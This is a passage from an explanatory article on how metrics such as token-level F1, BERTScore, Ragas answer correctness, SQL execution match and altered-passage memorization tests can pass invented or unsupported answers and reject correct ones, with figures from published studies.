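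The effect persists in longer answers. In *MedMeta* (2026), six model setups wrote conclusions from medical studies, once from the true findings and once from negated versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged a BERTScore of 0.855 with the true sources and 0.845 with the negated ones. Four of the other five setups scored slightly higher with the negated sources, and the fifth scored the same with both. All these differences were within the margin of error.

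SAS can score wrong names and dates too high and correct ones too low. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, looked for SAS scores that disagreed with human labels. In SQuAD, they found seven pairs of different answers that scored above 0.5 because the answers either shared a string of characters or could appear in the same context. Many invented names, dates and places meet one of these conditions. Among correct answers that SAS scored very low, the largest group involved names, such as two names for the same person.

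### What correct paraphrases gain

The main argument for semantic similarity is that it can recognize correct answers that share few words with the reference. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars" and two candidates, "consumers prefer imported cars" and "people like visiting places abroad". Token-level F1 gives the good paraphrase 0.25 and the wrong sentence 0.44. BERTScore can do better because "imported" and "foreign" have similar vectors. SAS can also recognize abbreviations. When the reference was "National Football League" and the response was "the NFL", Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus recorded scores of 0 for token-level F1, 0.50 for the one-vector metric and 0.90 for SAS.

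In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026) measured both the gain and the weakness. They had a small language model alter answers in eight ways, checked the results by hand and kept 500. For each metric they calculated the AUC, the chance that an answer with its meaning intact scores higher than one whose meaning has changed. Random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that answers with a changed meaning tend to score higher.

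| Type of change | Metric | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | BERTScore recall | 0.771 |
| Numbers | One-vector similarity | 0.111 |
| Numbers | Token-level F1 | 0.111 |
| Negation | BERTScore recall | 0.297 |
| Negation | BERTScore precision | 0.381 |

BERTScore also did well on rewritten grammar, scoring between 0.740 and 0.846 on changes to the passive voice and to indirect speech. Single-vector similarity did as badly as word matching on numbers. The exact values are uncertain because the 500 answers include only about 60 for each type of change, but the results agree with the larger tests of numbers and negation.

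Response E, "24,000,000 dollars", should gain from a metric that recognizes equal amounts. It will almost certainly score above the 0 it gets from token-level F1, but it may not overtake C. Opitz and Michail found that embeddings capture unit conversions poorly. Pairs such as "1 meter" and "100 centimeters" should have a similarity near 1, but in the two models they examined most closely, even the best-matched units reached only about 0.9. The models were also poor at matching numerals with number words. SAS has this problem too, and its score can depend on the order of the answers. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus got 0.09 for "11" followed by "eleven", and 0.89 in reverse order.

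### Where the pass mark comes from

Like token-level F1, a similarity score needs a threshold to separate passing answers from failing ones. Many developers use their software's default. In LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on top of language models, the default is 0.8, according to its page *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*. In an example on that page, "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against the reference "The sky is blue". The answer passes the example's threshold of 0.6 and would also pass the default. LlamaIndex warns that a high score doesn't mean an answer is correct.

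A raw score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning because embedding models use different parts of the scale. Cao found that most models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to sentence pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar, but models in the E5 family gave them scores between 0.6 and 1. With an E5 model, two sentences about different subjects could easily pass a threshold of 0.8. In another of LlamaIndex's examples, an apology for not having enough context to answer scored 0.722 against a paragraph about why the sky is blue.

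Zhang and colleagues rescale BERTScore because its scores fall in a narrow range. They calculate the average score b for a million pairs of random sentences and convert each score R to (R − b) ÷ (1 − b), so that unrelated text scores about 0. If b were 0.80, C's score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Rescaling makes scores easier to interpret, but it can't change which of two answers scores higher.

Rescaling can't give a numerical error the same score in every sentence either. *FinNuE* reports that BERTScore fails almost completely to score equal errors equally. A 2% deviation in "revenue rose 50%" should count the same as a 2% deviation in "margins reached 15%", but the scores depend on the wording around the figures, so a threshold that catches an error in one sentence may miss one of the same size in another.

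The six responses show that moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The scores for A, B, C and D come from the calculations above (A scores 1 because it is identical to the reference). The scores for E and F, 0.82 and 0.70, are invented.

| Threshold | Responses that pass | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A | None | B, E |
| 0.88 | A, C | C | B, E |
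| 0.80 | A, B, C, D, E | C, D | None |
| 0.65 | All six | C, D, F | None |

With these scores, no threshold accepts A, B and E without also accepting C. A bank might prefer a threshold of 0.95 and check the rejected answers by hand, while a developer who only needs a rough comparison of two systems might accept more errors.

A better way to set the threshold is to have people label some answers and choose the value that best reproduces their verdicts. When Bulian and colleagues did this for several metrics, the accuracy of token-level F1 rose from 76.0% to 82.9%, but that of BERTScore rose only from 70.3% to 70.9%. Changing the threshold helps little when wrong answers often score higher than right ones.

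### Scores that mix facts and similarity

Some metrics combine similarity with a check of individual claims. Ragas' *Answer Correctness* describes one that uses a language model to compare the statements in the response with those in the reference. It counts the statements that appear in both (TP), only in the response (FP) and only in the reference (FN), and calculates

**claim-level F1 = TP ÷ (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN)).**

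The final score is a weighted average of this figure and the embedding similarity of the two answers. The default weights in Ragas' *Metrics* are 0.75 for the claims and 0.25 for similarity.

In the running example, C has no correct claim, one false claim and one missing claim, so its claim-level F1 is 0. If its similarity is 0.90, its final score is 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. The mistaken abstention, F, also has a claim-level F1 of 0, but with a similarity of 0.70 its final score is 0.175. The similarity term therefore ranks an invented figure above an answer that gives no figure, although both scores would fall below any sensible threshold.

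The extra credit matters more when a false claim sits among true ones. In an example from Ragas, the reference is "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the response is "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879". One claim matches, one is false and one is missing, so claim-level F1 is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5. With an assumed similarity of 0.95, the final score is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.61. The answer would then pass a threshold of 0.6 that it would fail on claim-level F1 alone. A response with three correct claims out of four and one invented figure has a claim-level F1 of 0.75, and a similarity of 0.98 would raise its final score to 0.81.

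The similarity term raises the score whenever similarity is higher than claim-level F1, which is common for wrong answers in the right format. It lowers the score of correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. B has a claim-level F1 of 1, and a similarity of 0.86 would reduce its final score to 0.965. Developers can avoid both effects by setting the similarity weight to 0, but the score then depends entirely on the language model extracting and matching the claims correctly.

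### How much training on human judgments helps

Defenders of neural metrics can argue that most of these failures come from using general-purpose similarity for a task it was never trained to do. Results from Bulian and colleagues support this. They tested metrics on SQuAD answers that did not exactly match a reference, and measured how often each metric agreed with people about whether the answer and the reference were equivalent.

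| Metric | Accuracy, threshold of 0.5 | Accuracy, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| LERC | – | 80.7% |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% |

BEM made about 40% fewer errors than tuned token-level F1. BERTScore, which uses the same kind of network without training on equivalence, did worse than word matching. *CLEV* (2025) likewise found that, on individual answers, exact match usually agreed with people better than BERTScore did.

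BEM's result may not generalize to other trained metrics. LERC was trained on 40,000 human ratings of answer similarity, but it did slightly worse than tuned token-level F1 on these SQuAD answers. BEM had the advantage of being trained on answers to SQuAD questions. However, it also performed well in a small test on another dataset, where Bulian and colleagues agreed with its classification of 87% of 300 answers.

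LERC's advantage over word matching also varied in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022). The benchmark concerns systems that assess a summary by generating questions from one text, answering them from another, and deciding whether the answers from the two texts mean the same thing. The researchers labeled 600 pairs of answers, 200 in each of three settings, and chose the threshold that gave each metric its highest accuracy.

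| Method | TAC'08, compared with human summaries | SummEval, compared with human summaries | SummEval, compared with source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common verdict | 51.5% | 78.5% | 56.5% |
| Exact match | 64.5% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| Token-level F1 | 84.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| BERTScore | 81.0% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| LERC | 85.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% |

BERTScore never beat token-level F1, and LERC clearly beat it only in the second setting. The researchers attribute the difference to copying. Summarization models copy many phrases from the source document, so word matching works well on their summaries, but people tend to rephrase. A trained metric should therefore help most with answers in free prose and least with short names and figures copied from the source.

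Neither set of results establishes how trained metrics treat fabrication. BEM's 89.7% is an average over all kinds of differences, and its error rate on changed figures could be higher or lower. Its training answers also came from systems that copied text from a passage, so they included wrong selections but not invented details. When Bulian and colleagues tried BEM on a model's freely written answers, it generally accepted added specifics, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even though these could be hallucinations. D's claim about Brazil is an addition of this kind. BEM doesn't take the source as input, so it can't detect whether the annual report mentions Brazil.

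## What does execution match check, and how can a wrong query pass?

Token-level F1 and semantic similarity compare a response with a reference answer without using the source. Execution match scores systems that answer by writing a database query or a short program. It runs the model's query on the source and compares the result with that of a *reference query*, written by the test's makers for the same question. The score is 1 if the results match and 0 if they don't, and the average score over a test is the system's *execution accuracy*.

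Most research on the metric concerns SQL, the standard language for querying tables. In *text-to-SQL*, a model receives a question and the database's *schema* (a list of its tables and columns) and writes a query that should return the answer. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes the main benchmarks. Spider has 10,181 questions about 200 databases, and BIRD has 12,751 questions about 95 larger ones. Spider 2.0 has 632 problems from real company databases, many with more than a thousand columns.

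### The running example as a query

Suppose the company stores its revenue table in a database as "finances", with the columns "year" and "revenue" (in millions of dollars). The first row below is the reference query for "What was revenue in 2024?" The other rows are queries a model might write instead.

| Query | What it selects | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT revenue FROM finances WHERE year = 2024` | Revenue in 2024 | 24 | 1 |
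| `SELECT MAX(revenue) FROM finances` | The highest revenue in any year | 24 | 1 |
| `SELECT revenue FROM finances ORDER BY year DESC LIMIT 1` | Revenue in the latest year | 24 | 1 |
| `SELECT 24` | The number 24, without using the table | 24 | 1 |
| `SELECT revenue FROM finances WHERE year = 2023` | Revenue in 2023 | 20 | 0 |
| `SELECT sales FROM finances WHERE year = 2024` | A column that doesn't exist | Error | 0 |
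| `SELECT revenue FROM finances WHERE year = 'FY24'` | Rows with an invented label for the year | No rows | 0 |

Execution match gives no partial credit for a wrong figure. The 2023 query scores 0, whereas token-level F1 gave "$20 million" 0.5. The query with the invented column name also scores 0, because the database returns an error instead of a result.

However, three wrong queries pass. One returns the highest revenue and another returns the revenue for the latest year in the table, and 2024 happens to be the year in both cases. The third, `SELECT 24`, passes because the model already had the figure, perhaps from its training.

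In these cases the number is right, so someone who asks the question once gets a true answer, but the query doesn't express the question. A company that saved the "highest revenue" query for its monthly reports would get a wrong figure after the first bad year, and a benchmark that passes such queries overestimates how well the model will do on other data.

Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taming SQL Complexity* that business users can often accept less than strict equivalence. In the paper, two queries are "weakly equivalent" if they will most likely give the same results on the data people actually use, or if a trivial edit would make them equivalent. By that standard, the "latest year" query might be acceptable in a report that always covers the most recent year, but the "highest revenue" query would be acceptable only for a company whose revenue never falls.

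Some tests of table question answering also use a reference query but don't ask the model to write one. The model states an answer, such as "24", and the grader compares it with the reference query's result. A model tested this way can make up a number without consulting the table. With execution match, by contrast, the result normally comes from the data, and a made-up number can enter it only if the model writes the number into the query.

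### Rules for comparing two results

A result is a small table, so the test's makers have to decide which differences matter. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, give BIRD's official rule as a formula. For a model's query P, a reference query Q and a database D,

**execution match = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same set of rows, otherwise 0.**

Comparing results as sets ignores row order and repeated rows. If the question is "List annual revenue from highest to lowest", a query that returns 18, 20, 24 matches a reference result of 24, 20, 18, even though its order is backwards. A query that returns the same row five times also matches one that returns it once.

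Martín-Abellán and Kröll (2026) compared stricter and looser rules in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data*. They tested the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, on 49 questions about electricity meters and averaged the results over five runs. The scores below are from their simplest setup.

| Rule | Column order | Extra columns | Number of rows | Execution accuracy |
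|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Must match | Not allowed | Must match | 36.7% |
| Partial | Free | Not allowed | Must match | 37.1% |
| Relaxed | Free | Allowed | Must match | 54.7% |

Column order made almost no difference to the score, but allowing extra columns raised it by 17.6 percentage points. The model often returned useful context along with the answer, which passes only when extra columns are allowed. An example would be replying "2024, 24" to the question about revenue.

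The relaxed rule ignores extra columns, much as token recall ignores anything a response adds. If the finances table also had columns for costs and profit, a query for the whole 2024 row would pass whether the question was about revenue, costs or profit. The user would still have to work out which number was the answer. Requiring the same number of rows at least prevents a model from passing by returning the entire table.

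Even the strict rule in this experiment lets numbers differ by up to 0.01, so that rounding doesn't cause a false rejection. The effect of this fixed tolerance depends on the unit. Revenue grew by 20% in 2024, which a query could return as 0.2 or 20. If the reference result is 0.2, a wrong result of 0.209 passes. If both queries return percentages, the same error gives 20.9 instead of 20 and fails.

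### How often wrong queries pass by coincidence

In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) measured coincidental matches. They ran the queries that 21 systems had written for Spider on both Spider's own databases and many additional ones. On average, 6.5% of the queries matched the reference on Spider's database but not on all the others. The share was 3.6% for the easiest questions and 11.0% for the hardest, where one system reached 17.6%.

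Wrong queries probably pass more often on hard questions, because the correct queries contain more conditions and some of those conditions may not affect the result on the test data. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a query should select employees with a salary above $50,000. If all the relevant employees in the test database earn more than that, a query without the salary condition also passes.

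*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case from BIRD. The question is which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and a query that sorts them as text can pick the wrong driver because "11:00" comes before "2:05" in alphabetical order. This mistake went undetected on the original data, until Jin and colleagues added a lap of just over 11 minutes. In a sample of 100 BIRD questions, they had to add data for six to stop wrong queries from passing.

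### Testing queries on several databases

In the running example, adding a row for 2021 with revenue of 30 exposes the "highest revenue" query, because it now returns 30 while the reference still returns 24. It does not expose the other two wrong queries. The table shows three changes to the data, each of which exposes a different wrong query. Results in bold differ from the reference.

| Query | Original table | Add 2021: 30 | Add 2025: 22 | Change 2024 to 26 |
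|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 24 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Highest revenue | 24 | **30** | 24 | 26 |
| Latest year | 24 | 24 | **22** | 26 |
| `SELECT 24` | 24 | 24 | 24 | **24** |

A *test suite* is a set of databases on which a model's query must return the same result as the reference query every time. Zhong and colleagues developed a way to build one automatically.

1. For each reference query, a program writes "neighbor" queries that differ from it in one respect. It may change "age ≥ 34" to "age > 34", replace a name or delete a condition. A reference query has 94 neighbors on average.
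2. The program fills 1,000 databases with random data that fits the schema. It includes values close to those in the reference query, such as 34 and 35, because these are most likely to reveal a small error.
3. It keeps a database only if the reference and some neighbor give different results on it, and no database kept so far separates those two queries.

The third step reduces the 1,000 databases to an average of 42 per question. These distinguish more than 99% of the neighbors from the reference, and most of the rest are equivalent to the reference. Spider's original databases fail to distinguish 5% of them. The larger test is still practical, since running all the reference queries takes 75 minutes on one processor, up from about one minute.

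Random data can still miss rare cases. To tell "younger than the average dog" from "no older than the average dog", a database needs a dog of exactly average age. Random data can also be unrealistic and cause correct queries to be rejected. In a basketball database, "team A won" and "team A scored more points" mean the same thing, but a random database may contain a game that team A won with fewer points. A model whose query compared the scores would then fail the check.

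Klopfenstein and colleagues look for a database on which the two queries being compared return different results. Their program treats the contents of a small database as unknowns, translates both queries into logical conditions, and searches for values that make the results differ. For example, if one query selects IDs above 1 and the other selects IDs above 2, the program finds a database with a single row whose ID is 2. If it finds nothing, the queries are equivalent on every database up to the chosen size, but they could still differ on a larger one. No program can decide equivalence for all pairs of SQL queries.

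When the researchers applied this test to ten systems on BIRD, accuracy fell by 11.3–14.2% and the ranking changed substantially. But not all of the drop came from wrong queries that had passed, because when a model's query and the reference disagreed, it was often the reference that was wrong.

Habibollah and Rafiei (2026), in *SynSQL*, had language models write a second database for each question, using the question and the schema but not the reference query. A model's query had to match the reference on both databases. On the part of Spider 2.0 that they tested, GPT 5.4's score fell from 40.0% to 25.9% with the most demanding set of generated databases. On BIRD, five systems lost between 5.5 and 9.1 percentage points but kept the same ranking. Two of the four systems tested on Spider swapped ranks.

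### Checking the program as well as its result

Another remedy is to compare the calculation itself. *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 8,281 questions that finance professionals wrote about companies' earnings reports. Each question comes with a reference program of up to five steps, which can use ten operations, such as adding, dividing and averaging a table row.

FinQA reports both execution accuracy, which checks the final result, and *program accuracy*, which checks whether the predicted and reference programs do the same calculation. Program accuracy replaces each number with a symbol and tests whether the programs are mathematically equivalent, so two programs for (a + b) − (c + d) match even if one computes c + d first.

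Suppose the question is whether revenue was higher in 2024 than in 2023. The reference program tests whether 24 is greater than 20 and returns "yes". If a model's program compares 2024 with 2022 by mistake, it tests whether 24 is greater than 18 and also returns "yes". Its execution match is 1, but it fails the program check because 18 and 20 are different arguments. A wrong program is especially likely to return the right answer by coincidence on yes-or-no questions, where a random guess is right half the time.

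But the program check can reject correct answers. Someone could calculate average revenue with the averaging operation or by adding the three figures and dividing by three. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a question may have several correct programs. When two outside finance professionals answered 200 of the questions, they averaged 91.2% on execution accuracy and 87.5% on program accuracy. Some of the gap could be luck, but it seems more likely that the experts used valid methods that differed from the reference.

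This problem is worse in SQL, which offers many ways to write the same query. In Martín-Abellán and Kröll's test, 54.7% of the large model's queries returned the right values under the relaxed rule, but only 15.5% had the same structure as the reference, even after a program removed superficial differences. A developer who required the same structure would therefore reject most of the queries that returned the right values.

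### Where invention can enter

A query on the finances table can return 42 only if it contains that number or calculates it, for example by mistakenly adding the figures for 2022 and 2024. That sum comes from real data but is the wrong answer, and execution match gives it 0 because the reference query returns 24.

However, execution match checks only the query's result, not the sentence that many systems then write for the user. The table shows how it would score the six responses from the running example, depending on the query used for each.

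| Response | Result of the model's query | Execution match | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and E: $24 million in three forms | 24 | 1 | Accept |
| C: "$42 million", digits swapped while writing | 24 | 1 | Reject |
| C: "$42 million", from a faulty sum | 42 | 0 | Reject |
| D: "$24 million, driven by sales in Brazil" | 24 | 1 | Reject as it stands |
| F: "The report does not say" | No rows | 0 | Reject |

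Execution match gives A, B and E the same score, which neither token-level F1 nor semantic similarity did. But C passes if the model ran the right query and then misreported the result, and D passes despite its unsupported claim about Brazil. Martín-Abellán and Kröll therefore graded their system's explanations separately, by checking whether every claim could be traced to the query's result. The large model's explanations averaged 4.64 out of 5 when it had no background material on electricity metering, and 4.29 when it did. The researchers attribute the drop to background remarks that the result did not support, which is the same problem as in D.

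If a model invents the name of a column or table in a query, the database returns an error, so invented names are easy to catch. Strong models now produce few queries that fail to run. In the same experiment, 53.5% of the queries from the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 ran, compared with 98.8% of those from the large version. But 45.3% of the large version's queries failed to match the reference even under the relaxed rule. Almost all of these ran normally but returned a different result, so they produced no error message.

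A model can also invent a value to filter by, such as the label "FY24". The database finds no matching rows and returns an empty result, which passes only if the reference result is empty too. Habibollah and Rafiei found that 7.45% of Spider's reference queries return nothing on the original databases, so any query that returns nothing passes on those questions. One of these reference queries looks for cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000. Because the limits are in the wrong order, it returns nothing on any database, so adding databases can't fix the problem. *R3-SQL* (Han, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) leaves out questions with an empty reference result. Counting questions have a similar weakness, since a count with an invented filter returns 0 and matches any reference result of 0.

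#### Counting invented identifiers

The most direct way to measure how much of a query is made up is to look up every name in it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2025) does this for SPARQL, a query language for *knowledge graphs*, which store facts as links between things. The paper uses Wikidata, a graph where every person, place and relation has a code called a URI, such as Q937 for Albert Einstein. Since the digits have no meaning, a model without a lookup tool has to produce them from memory, and a slightly wrong code may belong to something else or to nothing.

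The *URI hallucination* rate is the percentage of queries with at least one code missing from the researchers' list of codes. They tested three models, the most capable of which was GPT-4o. Each model wrote queries in three ways: from memory, with a list of likely codes provided beforehand, and by describing each item in words for a search program to find the code afterwards. Averaged over models and datasets, the rate was 75.42% from memory and 8.71% with the list of likely codes. It was close to zero with the search program, because the program can only return codes that exist.

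GPT-4o's results on about 6,000 questions show how invention relates to correctness. The last column gives an F1 score calculated from the items that the two queries return rather than from words. If the reference query returns four films and the model's query returns three of them plus one other, the F1 is 0.75, or 75 on the scale used here.

| Method | Queries with an invented code | Queries with exactly the right entity codes | Average F1 of results |
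|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 81.02% | 7.04% | 17.27 |
| List of codes beforehand | 4.88% | 82.27% | 58.85 |
| Lookup afterwards | 0.01% | 79.12% | 62.23 |

Lookup afterwards eliminated almost all invented codes, but about a fifth of the queries still had the wrong set of entity codes. A query about the wrong person uses a real code and returns real facts, so this measure doesn't count it as hallucination. The measure can also overstate invention, because it checks codes against a list of only those used in the dataset. A real Wikidata code missing from that list would count as invented.

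A count of this kind requires a list of valid names, and execution match requires a reference query, which developers rarely have for questions real users ask. Arif and Singh (2026) propose an LLM judge for such cases in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*. The judge compares the question with the query but doesn't see the schema, and it is instructed to assume all table and column names are valid. It therefore can't catch an invented column, although running the query would.

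### Good queries that fail

Execution match also rejects correct queries when the output differs in a harmless way. For example, a model asked for the oldest person in a database might return everyone's name and age, oldest first. Zhong and colleagues consider this a reasonable reply, but it doesn't match a reference that returns one name. In the running example, a query that multiplied revenue by a million would return 24000000 and fail, although that is the right amount in dollars. Looser comparison rules help with some of these cases, but Martín-Abellán and Kröll's domain experts accepted some queries that even the relaxed rule had rejected.

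Sometimes the required format isn't in the question. Jin and colleagues found seven questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0, whose reference queries remove quotation marks from the output. None of the questions includes this requirement, so a model that keeps the quotation marks fails all seven.

Ambiguous questions cause false rejections too. One BIRD question asks how many male patients who had tests between 1995 and 1997 and were diagnosed with Behçet's disease did not stay in the hospital. Klopfenstein and colleagues point out that the reference query counts examinations, while a model's query counted patients. Either reading is defensible, depending on whether the user is asking about the hospital's workload or the number of people affected. Both queries return 2 on BIRD's database, so the model passed. If one of these patients had had two examinations, the model would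 have failed. More thorough testing can therefore cause a false rejection when a question has two reasonable readings.

A newer problem comes from databases that let a query call a language model, for instance to select the positive reviews in a table. Two correct queries can then return different rows because the language model's judgments vary. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) tested execution match on such queries in two database systems. Execution match accepted only 36% of the correct queries in one system and 25% in the other, while an LLM judge that compared the logic of the queries accepted 76% and 92%. The samples were small, since the percentages imply about 25 correct queries in the first system and 12 in the second.

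### Errors in the reference queries

Every form of execution match assumes that the reference query is right. Jin and colleagues checked this assumption for 498 BIRD questions and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that have public reference queries. An AI agent examined each example by running its own test queries. Human SQL experts then reviewed everything it flagged and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere. They found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD examples and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples. An earlier audit of the same BIRD questions had found errors in 32.3%.

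An example can contain more than one type of error.

| Type of error | BIRD (263 faulty examples) | Spider 2.0-Snow (76 faulty examples) |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't follow the logic of the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query misinterprets the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| The author lacked knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| The question or the required output is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |

Some of the errors are simple slips, such as swapping latitude and longitude in one Spider 2.0-Snow query. Others come from not knowing the subject well. For example, several BIRD queries about Formula 1 leave out drivers who finished a lap or more behind the winner.

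These error rates don't mean that more than half of all scores are wrong. An ambiguous question counts as an error even if its reference query is reasonable, and a faulty query may still return the right result. Jin and colleagues also audited a version of Spider 2.0 that predates the October 2025 update to its reference queries.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 questions from BIRD's development set, the part that researchers use for their own testing. They corrected 48 of them and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions. After the corrections, twelve systems scored higher, four scored lower, and the ranking changed considerably.

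| System | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. For 12 of the questions it gained, Jin and colleagues had corrected only the reference query. In 11 of those cases, CHESS's original query agreed with the corrected version, so a good answer had been marked wrong because of the old reference. With only 100 questions, each one is worth a percentage point, so some of the smaller moves in the ranking may be chance. But the old ranking on the sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the old ranking on the full development set, and only 0.32 with the new ranking.

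Faulty references also let wrong queries pass if the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference. The system SFT CodeS-15B passed two questions because both its query and the reference counted duplicates that they should have removed, and it failed both once the researchers corrected the references. After the corrections, each system passed an average of 16.4 questions that it had previously failed and failed 8.0 that it had previously passed, though some of these changes occurred because the researchers had also reworded questions.

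Matches on faulty questions must now make up a sizable part of the best scores. Han and colleagues reached 75.03% on BIRD's development set, but if the sample that Jin and colleagues corrected is representative, only about 52% of its questions are free of errors. Even a system that got every error-free question right would need another 23 percentage points from faulty questions to reach that score.

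## Can an answer match the reference and still be unsupported by the source?

Token-level F1 and semantic similarity don't use the source, so an answer the model learned in training gets a full score for matching the reference, even if the source doesn't contain it.

Changing the source in the running example shows the problem. Suppose newspapers reported the company's 2024 revenue, so the model may have learned the figure in training. In the second row below, the report no longer gives the 2024 figure. In the last two rows, it gives $26 million instead.

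| 2024 revenue in the source | Response | F1 against "$24 million" | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 million | "$24 million" | 1 | Yes |
| Deleted | "$24 million" | 1 | No |
| $26 million | "$24 million" | 1 | No |
| $26 million | "$26 million" | 0.5 | Yes |

Semantic similarity also gives "$24 million" a perfect score in the first three rows, because the response is identical to the reference. In the last row, the model's answer correctly reflects the altered report but gets the same F1 as the fabricated "$42 million". Execution match mostly avoids this problem because query results come from the data.

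When the source states the reference answer, as in an ordinary test, a response that matches it and adds nothing is supported, wherever the model got it. But in retrieval-augmented generation, the search may miss the right passage, and the model can still match the reference, since Joren and colleagues found that models often answer correctly from insufficient sources. A high score earned from memory is also weak evidence of how the system will do on new documents, such as next year's report.

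### Tests with altered passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) developed a way to measure how often a model answers from memory when the source gives a different answer.

1. A program selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place.
2. It replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, which becomes the new reference answer.
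3. The model answers each question once with the original passage and once with the altered one.
4. The researchers keep only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage.

For example, one passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and an altered version replaces Germany with Taiwan. A model that relies on the altered passage should answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the US fought in World War I, but the model in the example still answered "Germany".

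The *memorization ratio* summarizes the results. If p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute,

**memorization ratio = p_o ÷ (p_o + p_s).**

If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, its ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%.

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a language model they trained to answer from a single retrieved passage. After training on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, T5 rarely gave the substitute answer on more than half of the questions, and it gave the original answer on up to 20%. After training on questions about news articles, it gave the original answer on up to 75%. Larger versions of T5 relied on memory more than smaller ones did.

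Some of these errors may come from the passages, since swapping one name can leave a text that makes little sense. In a sample of passages, people found the intended answer in 82% of the altered ones and 91% of the originals. Training on altered passages reduced the model's reliance on memory to negligible levels.

Later experiments found much less reliance on memory under other conditions. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested FiD, a model that reads many passages at once. When FiD was trained with multiple passages per question and the search reliably found passages containing the answer, its memorization ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on a trivia dataset.

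*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile the conflicting results. It reports that 47% of answers in Longpre and colleagues' experiment came from the models' memory, and contrasts this with a 2024 experiment in which models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. The later experiment used fluent passages that supported the new answer throughout, whereas the earlier one only swapped a name.

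The same paper cites a recent result for GPT-5.2 on questions it was supposed to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included a highly plausible passage that contradicted the right answer. Following the passage counts as a failure in that test, but in grounded question answering the model should do this. The 33.7% of answers that were still correct would then be the problem, because they came from memory and contradicted the source. Telling the model to use only the passage would probably reduce that share.

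Models also seem to follow the source least on the facts where they need it most. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that conflicting passages had the least influence for facts that change over time or are disputed. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted a passage's influence better than how well known the fact was. A company's revenue changes every year, so a model may be especially likely to repeat an old figure when the source gives a new one.

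Developers can't yet count on making a model follow its source by adjusting the model's internals. Researchers have identified *attention heads*, small components of a language model, that seem to draw mainly on either the model's memory or the source. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that these heads can switch roles when the conflict between memory and source changes slightly, so adjusting one head may not work reliably.

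An altered-passage test can use an ordinary reference-based metric because the reference changes along with the source. The choice of metric still matters, because F1 would give the remembered answer "$24 million" a score of 0.5 against the new reference "$26 million". Longpre and colleagues avoided this by using exact match. However, the test only measures a model's general tendency to answer from memory. A metric has to compare a particular response with the source to determine whether that response is supported.

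### How F1 and hallucination can diverge

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, report F1 alongside a measure that does use the source:

**answer hallucination rate = answers with at least one unsupported claim ÷ all answers.**

An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer contains a claim that the source doesn't support. In an example from the paper, an answer correctly gives 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, but it counts as hallucinated because it adds construction details that aren't in the source.

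The table shows results on questions from RAGTruth, a collection of sources and model responses with human labels for hallucinations. *Fine-tuning* means further training on examples of the task. F1 ranges from 0 to 100.

| System | Qwen3-8B: F1 | Qwen3-8B: hallucination rate | Llama3-8B: F1 | Llama3-8B: hallucination rate |
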